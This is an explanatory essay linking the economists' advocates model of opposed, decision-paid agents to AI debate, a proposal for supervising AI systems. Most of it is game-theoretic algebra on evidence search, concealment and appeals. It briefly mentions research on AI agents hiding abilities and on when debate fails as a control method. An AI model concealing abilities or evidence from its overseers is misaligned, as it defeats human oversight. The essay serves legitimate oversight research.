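# Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates model as background for AI debate

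## What is the advocates model, what is AI debate, and did one draw on the other?

The advocates model and AI debate address the same problem. A decision-maker relies on people or machines that have the relevant information, or could find it with effort. They may have interests of their own, so the decision-maker cannot take their reports on trust, and often lacks the time or knowledge to check them. The advocates model is an economic theory that Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) put in its finished form in *Advocates*. It explains when two people paid to argue opposite sides serve the decision better than one impartial expert. AI debate is a method of training AI systems that Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*. Two systems argue before a human judge, and each is rewarded for winning.

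### A trial and its parts

A criminal trial contains nearly everything the economic model needs. The jury, or the judge where there is no jury, is the decision-maker: the person or body that must choose and depends on others for information. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer are advocates. An advocate, in the economists' sense, is an agent who gains only when the decision favours one assigned side. The reward makes the agent partisan, and belief has nothing to do with it; a defence lawyer may privately think the client guilty and will argue for acquittal all the same. Some legal systems work differently. They give the inquiry to a magistrate who collects evidence both for and against the accused. Such a magistrate is a neutral investigator, a single agent whom the decision-maker asks to look on both sides. (Dewatripont and Tirole's word is "nonpartisan".)

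How these people are rewarded matters more here than their temperament. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, pointed out that a plaintiff pays a lawyer according to whether the lawyer wins and how much the court awards, whatever the quality of the evidence. Voters often reward politicians in the same way. These are decision-based rewards, which depend on what the decision-maker decided and not on what evidence the agent produced. Tirole expected such rewards because it is hard to specify in a contract, in advance, what useful information would look like. He admitted to overstating the point, since colleagues do remember who made a good case and this helps careers, but he left out those direct rewards to study the effect of decision-based rewards alone.

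The evidence in the model is hard evidence, such as a document, which an agent can hide but cannot forge. The decision-maker chooses the status quo, a middle option between the two sides, when there is no evidence or when the evidence on the two sides cancels out. A trial has no obvious middle verdict, so Tirole's illustrations come from government. A sum of money could go to one constituency, to another, or to both equally, and an energy policy could shift towards nuclear power, shift towards coal, or stay as it is.

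### From a lecture on government to "Advocates"

The advocates model began with a question about government. On 29 April 1992 Tirole, a French economist with posts in Toulouse and at MIT, gave the Hicks lecture at Oxford, and the written version followed in March 1993. He asked why governments are set up to have internal conflicts, when an economist might have expected better policy from officials who all pursued the general good. No ministry has the job of maximising social welfare. The ministry of labour defends wage earners, the ministry of industry promotes industry, and a member of parliament speaks for one constituency.

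The last two main sections of the lecture, based on preliminary work with Mathias Dewatripont of the Université Libre in Brussels, offer separate explanations. The first is about control: a public enterprise has reason to keep its costs down if overspending would shift control of it from a friendly ministry to a strict finance ministry. The second, in section 8, is about information, and "Advocates" developed from it. Officials with opposed missions find and present evidence for rival policies, which gives the government a basis for deciding. Tirole assumed that the government then makes the best decision given that evidence. He called this a strong assumption and set aside the question of how political bodies actually use what they hear. The finished article appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in February 1999 (volume 107, pages 1–39).

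A decision-maker who can base rewards only on the final decision may learn more from two opposed advocates than from one neutral investigator. The advocates may also cost less, because they need a smaller rent (expected pay above the cost of an agent's effort). A neutral investigator who looks for evidence on one side has little reason to look on the other, because a second finding could cancel the first and lead back to the status quo, in which case the investigator is paid the same as for finding nothing.

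### The debate game of 2018

Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge alone. When people can do a task themselves, they can train an AI system by demonstration. When they cannot do it but can recognize a good result, as with a robot doing a backflip, they can score the system's attempts. On some harder tasks, a person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one even after hearing an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle. In the debate game, a second AI system points out the flaw, and the first can answer back.

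1. Both systems receive the same question.
2. Each system states an answer, and the two answers may coincide.
3. The systems take turns making statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which system won.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss, and each system tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

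The judge works from a plain instruction, for instance to pick whichever system "said the most useful true thing".

Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion may change at each step, and the exchange ends when one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge therefore sees a single line of argument, which two strong opponents have steered towards the deciding point, rather than a full list of the merits of both places. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go who could not say whether a given move was good can still count the score once two masters have played to the end.

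The debates take place during training, when one model can debate itself many times and learn from the wins and losses. Afterwards, a user can ask the model for an answer without a debate. More recently, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats debate as a way to help a weaker judge decide whether a stronger model's answer deserves a reward.

The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is so, a system that lies will tend to lose to an opponent that exposes it, and they hope that two well-matched systems will settle on telling the truth as convincingly as they can. They said the claim is empirical and has to be tested setting by setting. In their first, small test, two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, did not. One program argued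 for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels. With six pixels, the honest program won on 88.9 per cent of the images, whereas the judge could name the digit from six random pixels only 59.4 per cent of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2 and 48.2 per cent. The programs could choose which pixels to show but could not alter them, so the experiment tested debate over hard evidence but not debate in ordinary language.

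The theoretical support for AI debate comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory they take to solve. If one adviser supplies a solution, a judge who can carry out only quick checks can settle any problem whose solutions are quick to check. If two perfect players argue back and forth, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is far larger. For example, one player might state how many primes lie below some enormous number. If the count is wrong, the opponent says which half of the range contains the error, then which half of that half, until a single number remains and the judge tests whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues call such arguments "analogies only". The arguments also leave out economics, since the players have unlimited computing power and need no payment to search.

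### The citation record

Irving and colleagues do not cite "Advocates", or anything else on the economics of advocacy. They cite mostly machine learning research, along with some complexity theory, some psychology of biased reasoning, and a radio programme on competitive debating. They say they arrived at the idea of debate while trying to understand amplification, an earlier proposal in which a person breaks a hard question into easier ones and an AI system answers those.

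Irving and colleagues call law "a useful analogy". In court, experts explain technical matters to judges and juries with no knowledge of the field, and Irving and colleagues thought that a better understanding of when this process reaches the truth would help in designing debates between machines. They noted that their debaters, unlike lawyers, choose what to argue for. Because economists and AI researchers had both looked to the courtroom, much of the likeness between the two proposals could have arisen without any borrowing. A year later, Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, named economics and law among the fields whose researchers could help.

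The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has since put the question to economists directly. On the *Economic Theory and Game Theory* page of its research agenda, AISI invites work on what an AI system with aims of its own would choose to reveal, how this interacts with debate, and under what assumptions debate fails. The tools it lists include three classics. Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied cheap talk, messages that are free to send and that the receiver cannot verify. Milgrom (1981) studied disclosure, where a sender can withhold information but the receiver can verify whatever arrives. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) studied persuasion, where a sender decides in advance what the receiver will get to learn. The page does not mention "Advocates". The omission is substantive because in all three models the sender obtains the information without effort, while Dewatripont and Tirole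 ask how to get someone to go and look for it.

Among experimental papers, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to the economists' comparison of advocates with a neutral investigator. Michael and colleagues discuss the adversarial trial at some length, including its unequal lawyers and ambushes, and compare it with the inquisitorial system, which uses a neutral magistrate. They cite writers on law (Frankel, Findley and Frank) but not "Advocates". They also reject the magistrate for a different reason. In the economic model, a neutral investigator lacks an incentive to search on both sides. Michael and colleagues turn to debate because, in their view, an AI magistrate would need a direct incentive to seek the truth, and nobody yet knows how to provide one. Their experiment does not include a neutral investigator. It compares debate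 with consultancy, in which a single expert acts as an advocate without an opponent, arguing to the judge for a randomly assigned answer that is right half the time.

Two recent theoretical papers build models that an economist would recognise. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, imagine a politician who must decide whether to raise the minimum wage and hears two economists, one for and one against. Each must produce four historical examples, which the politician can verify. Since both can always find four, the politician learns nothing from the count and needs a rule that favours the side with more examples to choose from, such as preferring examples from countries with seven-letter names. The set-up is close to a contest between advocates with hard evidence, except that the two economists already know all the examples and need no effort to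 find them. Heckett and Conitzer cite the 2018 debate paper but not "Advocates".

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study how to set rules and rewards for AI agents whose aims and abilities are unknown. They had a grant from AISI's Alignment Project. Their agents can hide an ability but cannot fake one, which they compare to hard evidence. They cite Battaglini (2002) and Collina and others (2025) on competition between biased agents, and Kenton and others (2026) on using one model to criticise another during training. They cite neither "Advocates" nor the 2018 debate paper. The older economics that both they and Heckett and Conitzer cite is Green and Laffont (1986), on partly verifiable information.

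Searches of preprints and the web found no AI paper or post that cites "Advocates" in support of debate. One may exist, but on the evidence so far, readers are drawing the link themselves.

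## Why can two advocates do better than one neutral investigator?

The advantage Dewatripont and Tirole found for advocates follows from a few lines of algebra. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the 1999 model compactly before extending it, and Tirole's earlier lecture works through a simpler version of the same example. The two versions are the same in essentials.

### Three decisions and two searches

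A decision-maker has to choose A, B or the status quo. In Tirole's energy example, A might be a shift towards nuclear power and B a shift towards coal. A good reason for A and a good reason for B each exist independently with probability α. If only one of the reasons exists, the decision-maker should choose the option it supports. If both exist or neither does, the status quo is best.

An agent who looks for one of these reasons exerts effort K. The search produces hard evidence with probability q if the reason exists, and nothing otherwise. The chance that a search succeeds is x = αq, which is 0.25 when α and q are both one half. Nobody finds evidence without searching, and the decision-maker cannot see whether an agent has searched. Agents care only about their average pay net of effort, and their pay cannot fall below zero. They hand over whatever they find, although an advocate would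 sometimes prefer to withhold it.

When someone searches on both sides, there are four possible results:

| Evidence found | Probability | Probability at x = 0.25 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| For A only | x(1 − x) | 0.1875 | A |
| For B only | x(1 − x) | 0.1875 | B |
| For both | x² | 0.0625 | Status quo |
| None | (1 − x)² | 0.5625 | Status quo |

### Why pay follows the decision

If the decision-maker could promise K/x for each item of evidence, a single investigator would look for evidence on both sides and earn 2K on average, just covering the cost of the effort. Two advocates on the same terms would cost the same in total, so the decision-maker would have no reason to prefer them.

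Dewatripont and Tirole rule out piece rates by assuming that evidence is observable but not verifiable. Everyone involved can see the evidence, and the decision-maker acts on it. But a court could not tell whether the agent had delivered what a contract called for, though it could easily tell whether the decision was A, B or the status quo. Tirole's lecture had traced the problem to the difficulty of specifying useful information beforehand, and Tirole (1999) made the general point that nobody can give incentives to an agent whose performance they cannot describe in advance.

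The assumption of decision-based pay is stronger than it looks. Tirole pointed out that economists who call information observable but not verifiable usually also assume away any scheme that might reveal it. Such schemes can often work when the information is relevant to a later choice. For example, a person who has to pay a surcharge for one option over another reveals how much they prefer it. The evidence in the advocates model is relevant in this way. A decision-maker who has seen two conflicting findings knows that the status quo is right, while one who has seen nothing can only make a best guess. The two would generally pay different amounts to keep the status quo, and a sufficiently clever contract might exploit that difference. But Tirole also described the all-purpose schemes in this literature as abstract and unrealistic, so decision-based pay is best understood as an assumption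 about the contracts people actually write.

### One neutral investigator

Suppose the investigator receives w if the decision is A or B, and nothing if it is the status quo. Searching on one side brings xw − K on average. Searching on both sides brings 2x(1 − x)w − 2K, because the decision moves away from the status quo only if exactly one search succeeds. The investigator will search both sides only if the second amount is at least as large as the first, which simplifies to

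x(1 − 2x)w ≥ K.

The left-hand side is what the second search adds to the investigator's expected pay. If the search for A failed, finding evidence for B earns the investigator w, which adds x(1 − x)w on average. If the search for A succeeded, finding evidence for B cancels the evidence for A, the decision returns to the status quo, and the investigator loses w, which subtracts x²w on average.

The lowest pay that works is therefore w = K/[x(1 − 2x)], which gives the investigator a rent of 2xK/(1 − 2x) on top of the 2K that covers the effort. The rent grows with x because better searches cancel each other more often. Once x reaches one half, a second find is at least as likely to lose the reward as to earn it. No pay is then high enough, because raising w raises the possible gain and the possible loss in the same proportion.

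Paying the investigator for the status quo does not help. If the decision-maker pays w₀ for the status quo, the condition becomes x(1 − 2x)(w − w₀) ≥ K. Only the difference between the two payments matters, so the decision-maker also has to raise w by w₀ to keep the same incentive. When x is above one half, paying more for the status quo than for A or B would satisfy this inequality, but then the investigator could collect the higher payment by doing no work. Paying different rewards for A and B leaves the same limit at one half.

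If anything, the algebra is biased in the investigator's favor, because it assumes that the investigator commits to both searches before seeing the result of either. An investigator who searched for A first and found evidence would stop there at any value of x, because continuing would take effort and risk losing the reward already secured.

### Two advocates

Now the decision-maker hires one advocate for A and another for B, and pays each only when their own side wins. Suppose the advocate for B searches. The advocate for A then wins with probability x(1 − x) by searching and never wins without searching. Searching is worthwhile if x(1 − x)w ≥ K, so the lowest pay for a win is

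w = K/[x(1 − x)].

Each advocate expects to receive exactly K, which covers the effort and leaves no rent, at least with only one round of search. Together they cost 2K for any x below one. An advocate at this pay is indifferent between searching and not searching. Economists assume that an indifferent agent searches, and slightly higher pay would make searching strictly better. Each advocate also has reason to search even if the other doesn't, because an idle opponent raises the chance of winning by searching from x(1 − x) to x.

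With two advocates, conflicting evidence still cancels out, and an advocate still loses the reward when it does. A neutral investigator can avoid this by not looking for the conflicting evidence, but the advocate for A cannot, because someone else is searching for the evidence against A.

With K = 1, the figures are:

| x | Investigator's pay if A or B wins | Investigator's expected cost | Each advocate's pay for a win | Expected cost of both advocates |
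|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.50 | 2.25 | 11.11 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 8.00 | 3 | 5.33 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 12.50 | 6 | 4.17 | 2 |
| 0.5 | No pay is enough | – | 4.00 | 2 |

When evidence is rare, one investigator costs nearly the same as two advocates. The investigator costs 1.5 times as much as the advocates at x = 0.25 and three times as much at x = 0.4.

The decision-maker can pay for a search on one side alone, which costs 1, by offering K/x for a decision in favour of A and nothing otherwise. Adding the other side then costs a further 2 at x = 0.25 and 5 at x = 0.4 with a neutral investigator, but always 1 with advocates. If the second search is worth 3 to the decision-maker, they will pay a neutral investigator to do it at x = 0.25, but at x = 0.4 they will settle for half the evidence. Advocates can therefore save the decision-maker money or lead to a better-informed decision.

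The benefit comes from the partisan reward, and a second person adds nothing without it. Suppose x = 0.25 and two people each search one side, but both are paid whenever the decision is A or B. Like the neutral investigator, each then worries that one find will cancel the other, so each needs 8 for a change of policy and expects to receive 3, for a total of 6. Conversely, if one person held both advocates' contracts, at 5.33 for either side, that person would search one side and stop, because one search would leave an average profit of 0.33 and two would leave nothing.

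### What the result depends on

The difficulty arises because the status quo can result from either conflicting evidence or no evidence. Suppose instead that a government dividing money between two regions split it equally when the evidence conflicted and postponed the decision when there was none. Pay could then depend on the decision alone and still differ between the two cases. The investigator would receive K/x for a decision in favour of one region, 2K/x for an equal split and nothing for a postponement. A single investigator would then search both sides for an expected payment of 2K.

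The investigator's condition also depends on c, the chance of finding evidence on both sides, and becomes (x − 2c)w ≥ K. The case worked out above assumes independent searches, so c = x². If proof for one side rules out proof for the other, c is zero, so evidence never cancels out and one investigator costs no more than two advocates.

Beniers and colleagues observed that, when there are only two options, a decision-maker inclined to reject a new project would first ask for the arguments in its favour, and would pay for a search against it only if the first search found something. Searching in this order saves on search costs even if it is easy to motivate one person to do both searches.

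In the simple example, one investigator does as well as two advocates if agents are paid piece rates instead of according to the decision. The advocates' advantage in Dewatripont and Tirole's model therefore depends on decision-based pay, but there may be other ways to reach the same conclusion. In a related model in *Partisan Advocates*, Kim (2014) let contracts depend on both the decision and the information an agent provides, and still found partisan agents cheaper to hire than impartial ones, especially when they act as advocates.

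The ban on negative pay explains the investigator's rent but not the breakdown at x = 0.5. Without the ban, the decision-maker at x = 0.25 could charge the investigator a fee of 1 to take the job and then pay 8 for a change of policy. The expected cost would fall from 3 to 2, the same as for the advocates. At x = 0.5, a fee would not help, because it lowers every payment equally and leaves the differences between them unchanged.

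Search also has to be costly and hidden. If the decision-maker could watch the investigator work, paying K for each search would be enough. If searching cost nothing, nobody would need a reward for it, though opposed parties might still help bring out information that would otherwise be withheld. Beniers and colleagues cite Milgrom and Roberts (1986), who studied interested parties that already have the information and can withhold it. A decision-maker too unsophisticated to draw conclusions from silence is more likely to hear the facts when the parties have conflicting interests.

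Finally, the decision-maker has to read the evidence correctly, and Beniers and colleagues set out what this requires. A failed search for evidence for B does not prove that there is no good reason for B, but it makes one less likely. With α and q both at one half, the probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3. A decision-maker who has evidence only for A should then choose A if wrongly keeping the status quo is more than half as bad as wrongly leaving it. If nobody had looked for evidence for B, the probability would still be 1/2, and the decision-maker should choose A only if wrongly keeping the status quo were the worse mistake. The absence of evidence for B is therefore informative only if someone had a reason to look for it, as the advocate for B does. When there is no evidence for either side, the status quo is the right choice as long as picking the wrong side is more than twice as bad as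 wrongly keeping the status quo.

The claim that advocates earn no rent depends on a decision-maker who isn't swayed by empty rhetoric. When x = 0.25, as before, an advocate who searches wins three times in sixteen. Suppose an idle advocate can win once in sixteen by talking well. Searching then raises the chance of winning by only two in sixteen, so the pay for a win has to rise from 5.33 to 8. Each advocate expects 1.50, and the pair cost 3, as much as a neutral investigator who reports to a careful decision-maker.

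In *Optimal Duplication of Effort in Advocacy Systems*, Palumbo (2004) keeps hidden effort and decision-based rewards but also lets agents manipulate information. Two advocates still do better in this model, because each keeps a check on the other. Palumbo found this mutual monitoring preferable both to penalizing detected manipulation and to having a separate agency monitor a neutral investigator.

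Dur reached a less favourable result in a model of political advisers, where competition makes them less willing to produce information. Competition can also discourage search in the advocates model. To search, an advocate without an opponent needs a reward of K/x, which is 4 at x = 0.25. An opponent whose evidence might cancel the find raises the required reward to 5.33. Dewatripont and Tirole's decision-maker sets the pay and can raise it to match. If the reward is fixed, for instance because it depends only on how much advisers care about the policy, adding an opponent may stop the search.

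### A laboratory test

Hoppe and Kusterer (2011), in *Conflicting tasks and moral hazard*, tested whether people make less effort when working on one task reduces the chance of success at another. They used a model closely related to the advocates model, in which a merchant sells two products through either one sales representative or two. The merchant cannot see who makes an effort, and sets wages according to which products sell. According to Kusterer's dissertation, 474 students at the University of Cologne took part, each playing a single round for money. Promoting a product cost the representative €2 and raised its chance of selling from 40 to 90 per cent. When the tasks conflicted, it also lowered the other product's chance by 30 percentage points.

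When the two tasks worked against each other, a single representative promoted both products in 36.7 per cent of cases. With two representatives, both products received a promotion in 75 per cent of cases. Without conflict, the figures were 87.7 per cent for one representative and 70 per cent for two. As the model predicts, a single representative was reluctant to promote both products only when the tasks conflicted.

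Using two representatives did not produce the predicted saving. In the conflict treatments, merchants should in theory have made an expected profit of €12.16 with one representative and €13.83 with two. They actually made €7.50 and €7.20, and the difference between those two figures is well within chance. Merchants offered more than they needed to, and representatives put in more effort than the wages justified. In the conflict treatment with one representative, 46 merchants made offers that Kusterer classes as fair. A purely selfish representative would have done nothing in response to 45 of these offers, but 39 of the 45 representatives who received them promoted at least one product, and 18 promoted both.

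Without conflict, one representative was clearly the better choice, as the theory predicts, with an average profit of €14.30 against €10.70 for two. In the experiment, a product can sell without any promotion, so two representatives each earn a rent, whereas a merchant with one representative can withhold the whole reward until both products sell. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, nobody finds evidence without searching, so advocates can be paid just the cost of the search.

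## What does advocacy cost, and when does it fail?

In the basic model, agents hand over everything they find, and the decision-maker acts on it honestly. Dewatripont and Tirole also looked at what happens when neither is true. They found that advocates have another advantage, which is that they have strong reasons to appeal against an abusive decision. But they also found that advocates manipulate and garble information, and that it can be worse to let interested parties plead their own cause than to have someone represent them.

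### Appeals

Suppose the evidence supports only B, and a biased judge chooses A anyway. A neutral investigator, who earns the same for either change of policy, has no reason to complain. If the judge chooses A when conflicting evidence makes the status quo right, the investigator even gains from the error. The investigator would appeal only if the judge wrongly kept the status quo. With two advocates, the advocate for B loses a reward if the judge chooses A when B was right, and the advocate for A loses one in the opposite case. In its summary of the argument, *Decision Rules and Information Provision* (Iossa and Palumbo, 2002) says that advocacy checks abusive decisions in both directions.

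The cheapest contract weakens this protection. When a search costs K and succeeds with probability x = 0.25, an advocate receives 5.33K for a win and nothing otherwise. The advocate therefore loses nothing if the judge picks the other side instead of the status quo, and has no reason to appeal. To provide one, the decision-maker has to pay something for the status quo as well, which sometimes means paying advocates who have done no work.

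### Who hides what

An investigator who has found evidence on both sides gains by hiding one piece, because the decision then moves away from the status quo and triggers the reward. Being able to hide evidence can make the investigator work harder. A second find can no longer take away the reward, so the second search is worthwhile on the same terms as for an advocate. Tirole noted that when x is above one half, society gets more effort by letting the investigator dispose of evidence freely. At x = 0.25, allowing concealment lowers the necessary pay for a change of policy from 8K to 5.33K, and the expected cost from 3K to 2.33K.

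However, hiding evidence makes decisions worse. When α and q are both one half, both searches succeed in one case in sixteen, and the decision-maker sees evidence for only one side because the investigator hides the other piece. One-sided evidence also becomes less reliable in general. When the decision-maker sees evidence for A alone, the probability that there is also a good reason for B is 3/7 if the investigator may have hidden a piece at random, compared with 1/3 if the investigator is candid. A decision-maker who thinks wrongly leaving the status quo is 1.5 times as bad as wrongly keeping it should therefore choose A if the investigator is candid, but keep the status quo if the investigator may have hidden evidence.

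Advocates hide evidence that hurts their own side. In the basic model they have no such evidence to hide, because each looks only for favourable evidence, but Tirole also considered advocates who come across the other side's evidence by accident. A ministry of the environment might learn that pollution is expensive to curb, or a ministry of energy might learn that nuclear power will be expensive. Hiding the fact does no harm if the opponent finds it too. If the opponent has found nothing, the decision-maker may keep the status quo when one side should have won. Tirole called this "excessive balancing". A neutral investigator who hides evidence tends to cause the opposite mistake, a change of policy when the evidence was balanced.

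Concealment by the parties can even be useful when the decision-maker is untrustworthy. In Iossa and Palumbo's model, either A or B is right, and some judges gain from choosing the wrong one. Each of two searches finds proof of the right answer with probability μ. If an honest investigator does both and reports the results, the judge has no proof with probability (1 − μ)². If each party does one search instead, the party the proof would hurt hides it, and the probability rises to 1 − μ. At μ = 0.5, the judge lacks proof in half of all cases instead of a quarter.

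If judges must choose the middle option whenever they have no proof, they have no room for abuse, and an honest investigator works better than opposing parties because less evidence stays hidden. If judges may instead use their own impressions of the case, a dishonest judge can safely choose the wrong side when an honest investigator finds nothing, because an appeal would find nothing either. Choosing the wrong side is riskier when the parties supply the evidence, because the winner may be hiding proof that an appeal will bring out.

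For example, suppose that half of all judges are dishonest, and that a dishonest judge gains 1 from the wrong decision but loses 3 if an appeal reverses it. The losing party pays 1 to appeal and gains 10 if the appeal succeeds. In equilibrium, a dishonest judge without proof chooses the wrong side 22 per cent of the time, and a losing party that has no proof appeals half the time. The wrong side wins in about 4 per cent of cases, compared with 12.5 per cent when the investigator supplies the evidence. Iossa and Palumbo found that when appeals are this cheap, punishing parties for hiding evidence is a mistake, because the prospect of an appeal uncovering that evidence restrains the judge. But the model assumes that an appeal uncovers everything the parties hid. And if an appeal cost more than about 3.3 in this example, nobody would appeal, and hiding evidence would only do harm.

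### Pleading one's own cause

Unlike a hired advocate, an interested party already has a stake in the outcome, but that stake may be too small or too large. At x = 0.25, a party that would gain 3K from winning will not search, because even without an opponent a search is worthwhile only if the prize is at least 4K. A party that would gain 50K will search, but it also has a much stronger reason than a modestly paid lawyer to hide or distort evidence. If the stakes are unequal, the decision-maker may hear from only one side, and the other may be silent just because it did not search.

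Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) point out in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* that the 1999 result also needs a decision-maker who can commit to payments based on the outcome. Nobody sets such payments for lobby groups deciding how many consultants to hire, or for drug companies choosing among clinical trials. An opponent may then discourage a party from searching for evidence, as with any fixed reward, or encourage it to search more, because it needs more evidence to counter the opponent's.

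### A second round of search

Even hired advocates become more expensive when evidence arrives over time. Beniers and colleagues divided the search into two periods. Everyone learns what has turned up after the first period, and an advocate who has found nothing can search again in the second at a further cost of K. With the same probabilities of one half as before, the first search succeeds with probability 1/4. If it fails, evidence is less likely to exist, so a second search succeeds with probability only 1/6.

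Suppose the advocate for A finds evidence in the first period and the advocate for B does not. B can no longer win. Its advocate can at best cancel out the evidence for A and restore the status quo, which pays nothing under the basic contract, so that advocate stops searching. To keep the search going, the decision-maker has to pay 6K for the status quo, which just covers the search cost of K when the chance of finding evidence is one in six. Pay for a win then has to rise to 12K, because an advocate who already expects 6K while neither side has evidence would otherwise have too little to gain from searching.

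An idle advocate now receives 6K whenever the opponent finds nothing in either period. This happens 62.5 per cent of the time, so doing nothing is worth 3.75K on average. An advocate who searches as intended expects to receive 6K and spends 1.75K on average, because a second search is necessary only three times in four. Each advocate therefore earns a rent of 4.25K, compared with none in the one-period model.

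Most of this rent disappears if the evidence surfaces only at the end of the second period. Neither advocate then learns that their side can no longer win, and the decision-maker does not have to pay for the status quo. Each advocate's rent falls to 0.5K rather than zero because the pay must be high enough to motivate a search at odds of one in six, which is more than the first search requires at odds of one in four.

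These rents do not make a neutral investigator the better choice. After finding evidence for A, an investigator would look for evidence for B only if the status quo paid more than A. But then the investigator would have done better not to look for evidence for A.

Beniers and colleagues showed that if the decision-maker tries to save money by offering new contracts after seeing the first period's results, both advocates will wait until the second period to search. Hiring a third person to continue the search would avoid this, but it is less attractive if work on a case makes later work on it more productive.

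Another solution is for the advocates to take turns. In most European countries, spending ministries first make the case for larger budgets, and the finance ministry then looks for reasons to cut them. In the model, the advocate for A searches in the first period and the advocate for B in the second. The decision-maker offers B's advocate 4K for the status quo if A's advocate has found evidence, and 4K for a decision in favour of B if not. Either way, B's advocate is paid exactly when their own search succeeds, and earns no rent. A's advocate receives 5.33K for a win and also earns no rent.

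The drawback is that each side now gets one search instead of two, so a good reason that exists is found only half the time rather than three-quarters. Giving each advocate two periods in turn recovers the lost information with a rent of 0.5K each, but the decision then takes four periods instead of two.

### Paying for evidence

A full piece rate would remove the investigator's handicap, but a smaller reward for evidence, such as the career benefit that Tirole conceded, can remove part of it. At x = 0.25, the full rate is 4K. If each piece of evidence improves the investigator's career prospects by 2K, whatever the decision, the pay for a change of policy can fall from 8K to 4K, and the rent from K to 0.5K. When x is one half or more, a partial payment is not enough, because the decision-based reward does nothing to encourage the second search and the payment for evidence has to cover that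 search's whole cost.

Paying for evidence does not eliminate the advocates' rents either. In the two-period model, the rate has to be 6K to motivate the second search, which again leaves each advocate a rent of 0.5K. Paying less for evidence found in the first period would tempt advocates to hide it or put off searching.

Kim found partisans cheaper to hire, even with contracts that depend on the evidence, possibly because a partisan already wants to win. If a partisan needs 5.33K to search and values winning at 2K, the decision-maker has to pay only 3.33K. An impartial person would need the full 5.33K.

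Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, describe two further motives to gather evidence, which work without performance pay. Their adviser shares the decision-maker's goals but has a different opinion about the facts. The adviser expects new evidence to persuade the decision-maker, and so has an extra reason to look for it. The adviser also knows that the decision-maker will suspect a silent adviser of hiding unwelcome evidence, and that only evidence can dispel the suspicion.

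An adviser who disagrees with the decision-maker does hide evidence against their preferred decision. Che and Kartik nevertheless concluded that a decision-maker should choose an adviser with at least a slightly different opinion, because a slight difference of opinion gives the adviser noticeably more reason to search for evidence and leads to almost no concealment. A slight difference in goals does not necessarily help, because the adviser would not expect the evidence to shift the decision in the direction they prefer.

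### When the parties already have the evidence

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985), Milgrom and Roberts asked when competition between informed parties brings out all the relevant facts. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows what kinds of information the parties might have, and what each party wants, may not need competition. For instance, if sellers can prove the quality of their products and buyers assume that a silent seller's product is the worst, every seller except the worst will reveal its quality. Competition is not generally enough for less sophisticated or less informed decision-makers, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

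Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition for full disclosure is that, whatever the truth is, someone must want it known. This condition can fail when two ministries compete for the same money, because both may keep quiet about a cheaper programme run by a third.

The model in *Advocates* relies on a promise of payment, but agents who are already informed may not need one. According to *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022), consulting opposed agents publicly, one after another, leaves everyone as well off as if all the facts were known, without binding promises or a mediator. This holds even if the agents might collude. No other equally simple procedure both achieves this outcome and withstands possible collusion.

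Disclosure is harder to secure when a party may have no evidence, because a silent party may have nothing to disclose. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, showed that an arbitrator can still learn from silence. Hearing two opposed parties is better than investigating alone, even if the arbitrator would be as well informed as the parties are on average. The advantage comes from putting the burden of proof on the party more likely to have evidence.

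Suppose a company and a customer are each right half the time. When right, the company can prove it 80 per cent of the time and the customer 40 per cent. If neither produces proof, the probability that the company is right is only 1/4, so the arbitrator should decide for the customer. The arbitrator is then wrong in 10 per cent of all cases. An arbitrator who investigates alone and finds proof 60 per cent of the time, whoever is right, has to guess in the remaining cases and is wrong in 20 per cent of all cases.

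In an earlier version, Shin (1996) traced the advantage to increasing returns, where each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last. If the company could prove its case 90 per cent of the time and the customer 30 per cent, the average would still be 60 per cent, but mistakes would fall to 5 per cent of cases. However, the arbitrator has to know which party is better informed. In the original example, placing the burden of proof on the customer would lead to mistakes in 30 per cent of cases.

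In a laboratory experiment, Block and Parker's *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (2000) compared adversarial and inquisitorial procedures in cases where the decisive facts never came out. The decision-makers did not draw the inferences from silence that Shin had described. Those in the adversarial procedure were more inclined than the others to divide the money equally. Failing to draw these inferences can lead to more mistakes. In the example of the company and the customer, an arbitrator who guessed whenever neither side had proof would be wrong in 20 per cent of cases, no better than one who investigated alone.

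The decision-maker may also have trouble weighing the evidence it receives. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compared a judge who relies on each party's most favourable piece of evidence with an ideal investigator who averages a neutral sample. The parties have better information but the investigator is neutral, and neither system is always better.

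Judging a case by each side's strongest fact is risky when one party can search more than the other. Suppose the facts are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and so favour neither side on balance. A party that examines nine facts can expect its best one to be worth 0.8, while an opponent that examines four can expect only −0.6. A judge who averages the two gets 0.1, which favours the party that searched more, and cannot correct for this without knowing how many facts each side examined.

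## How much of the argument carries over to AI debate?

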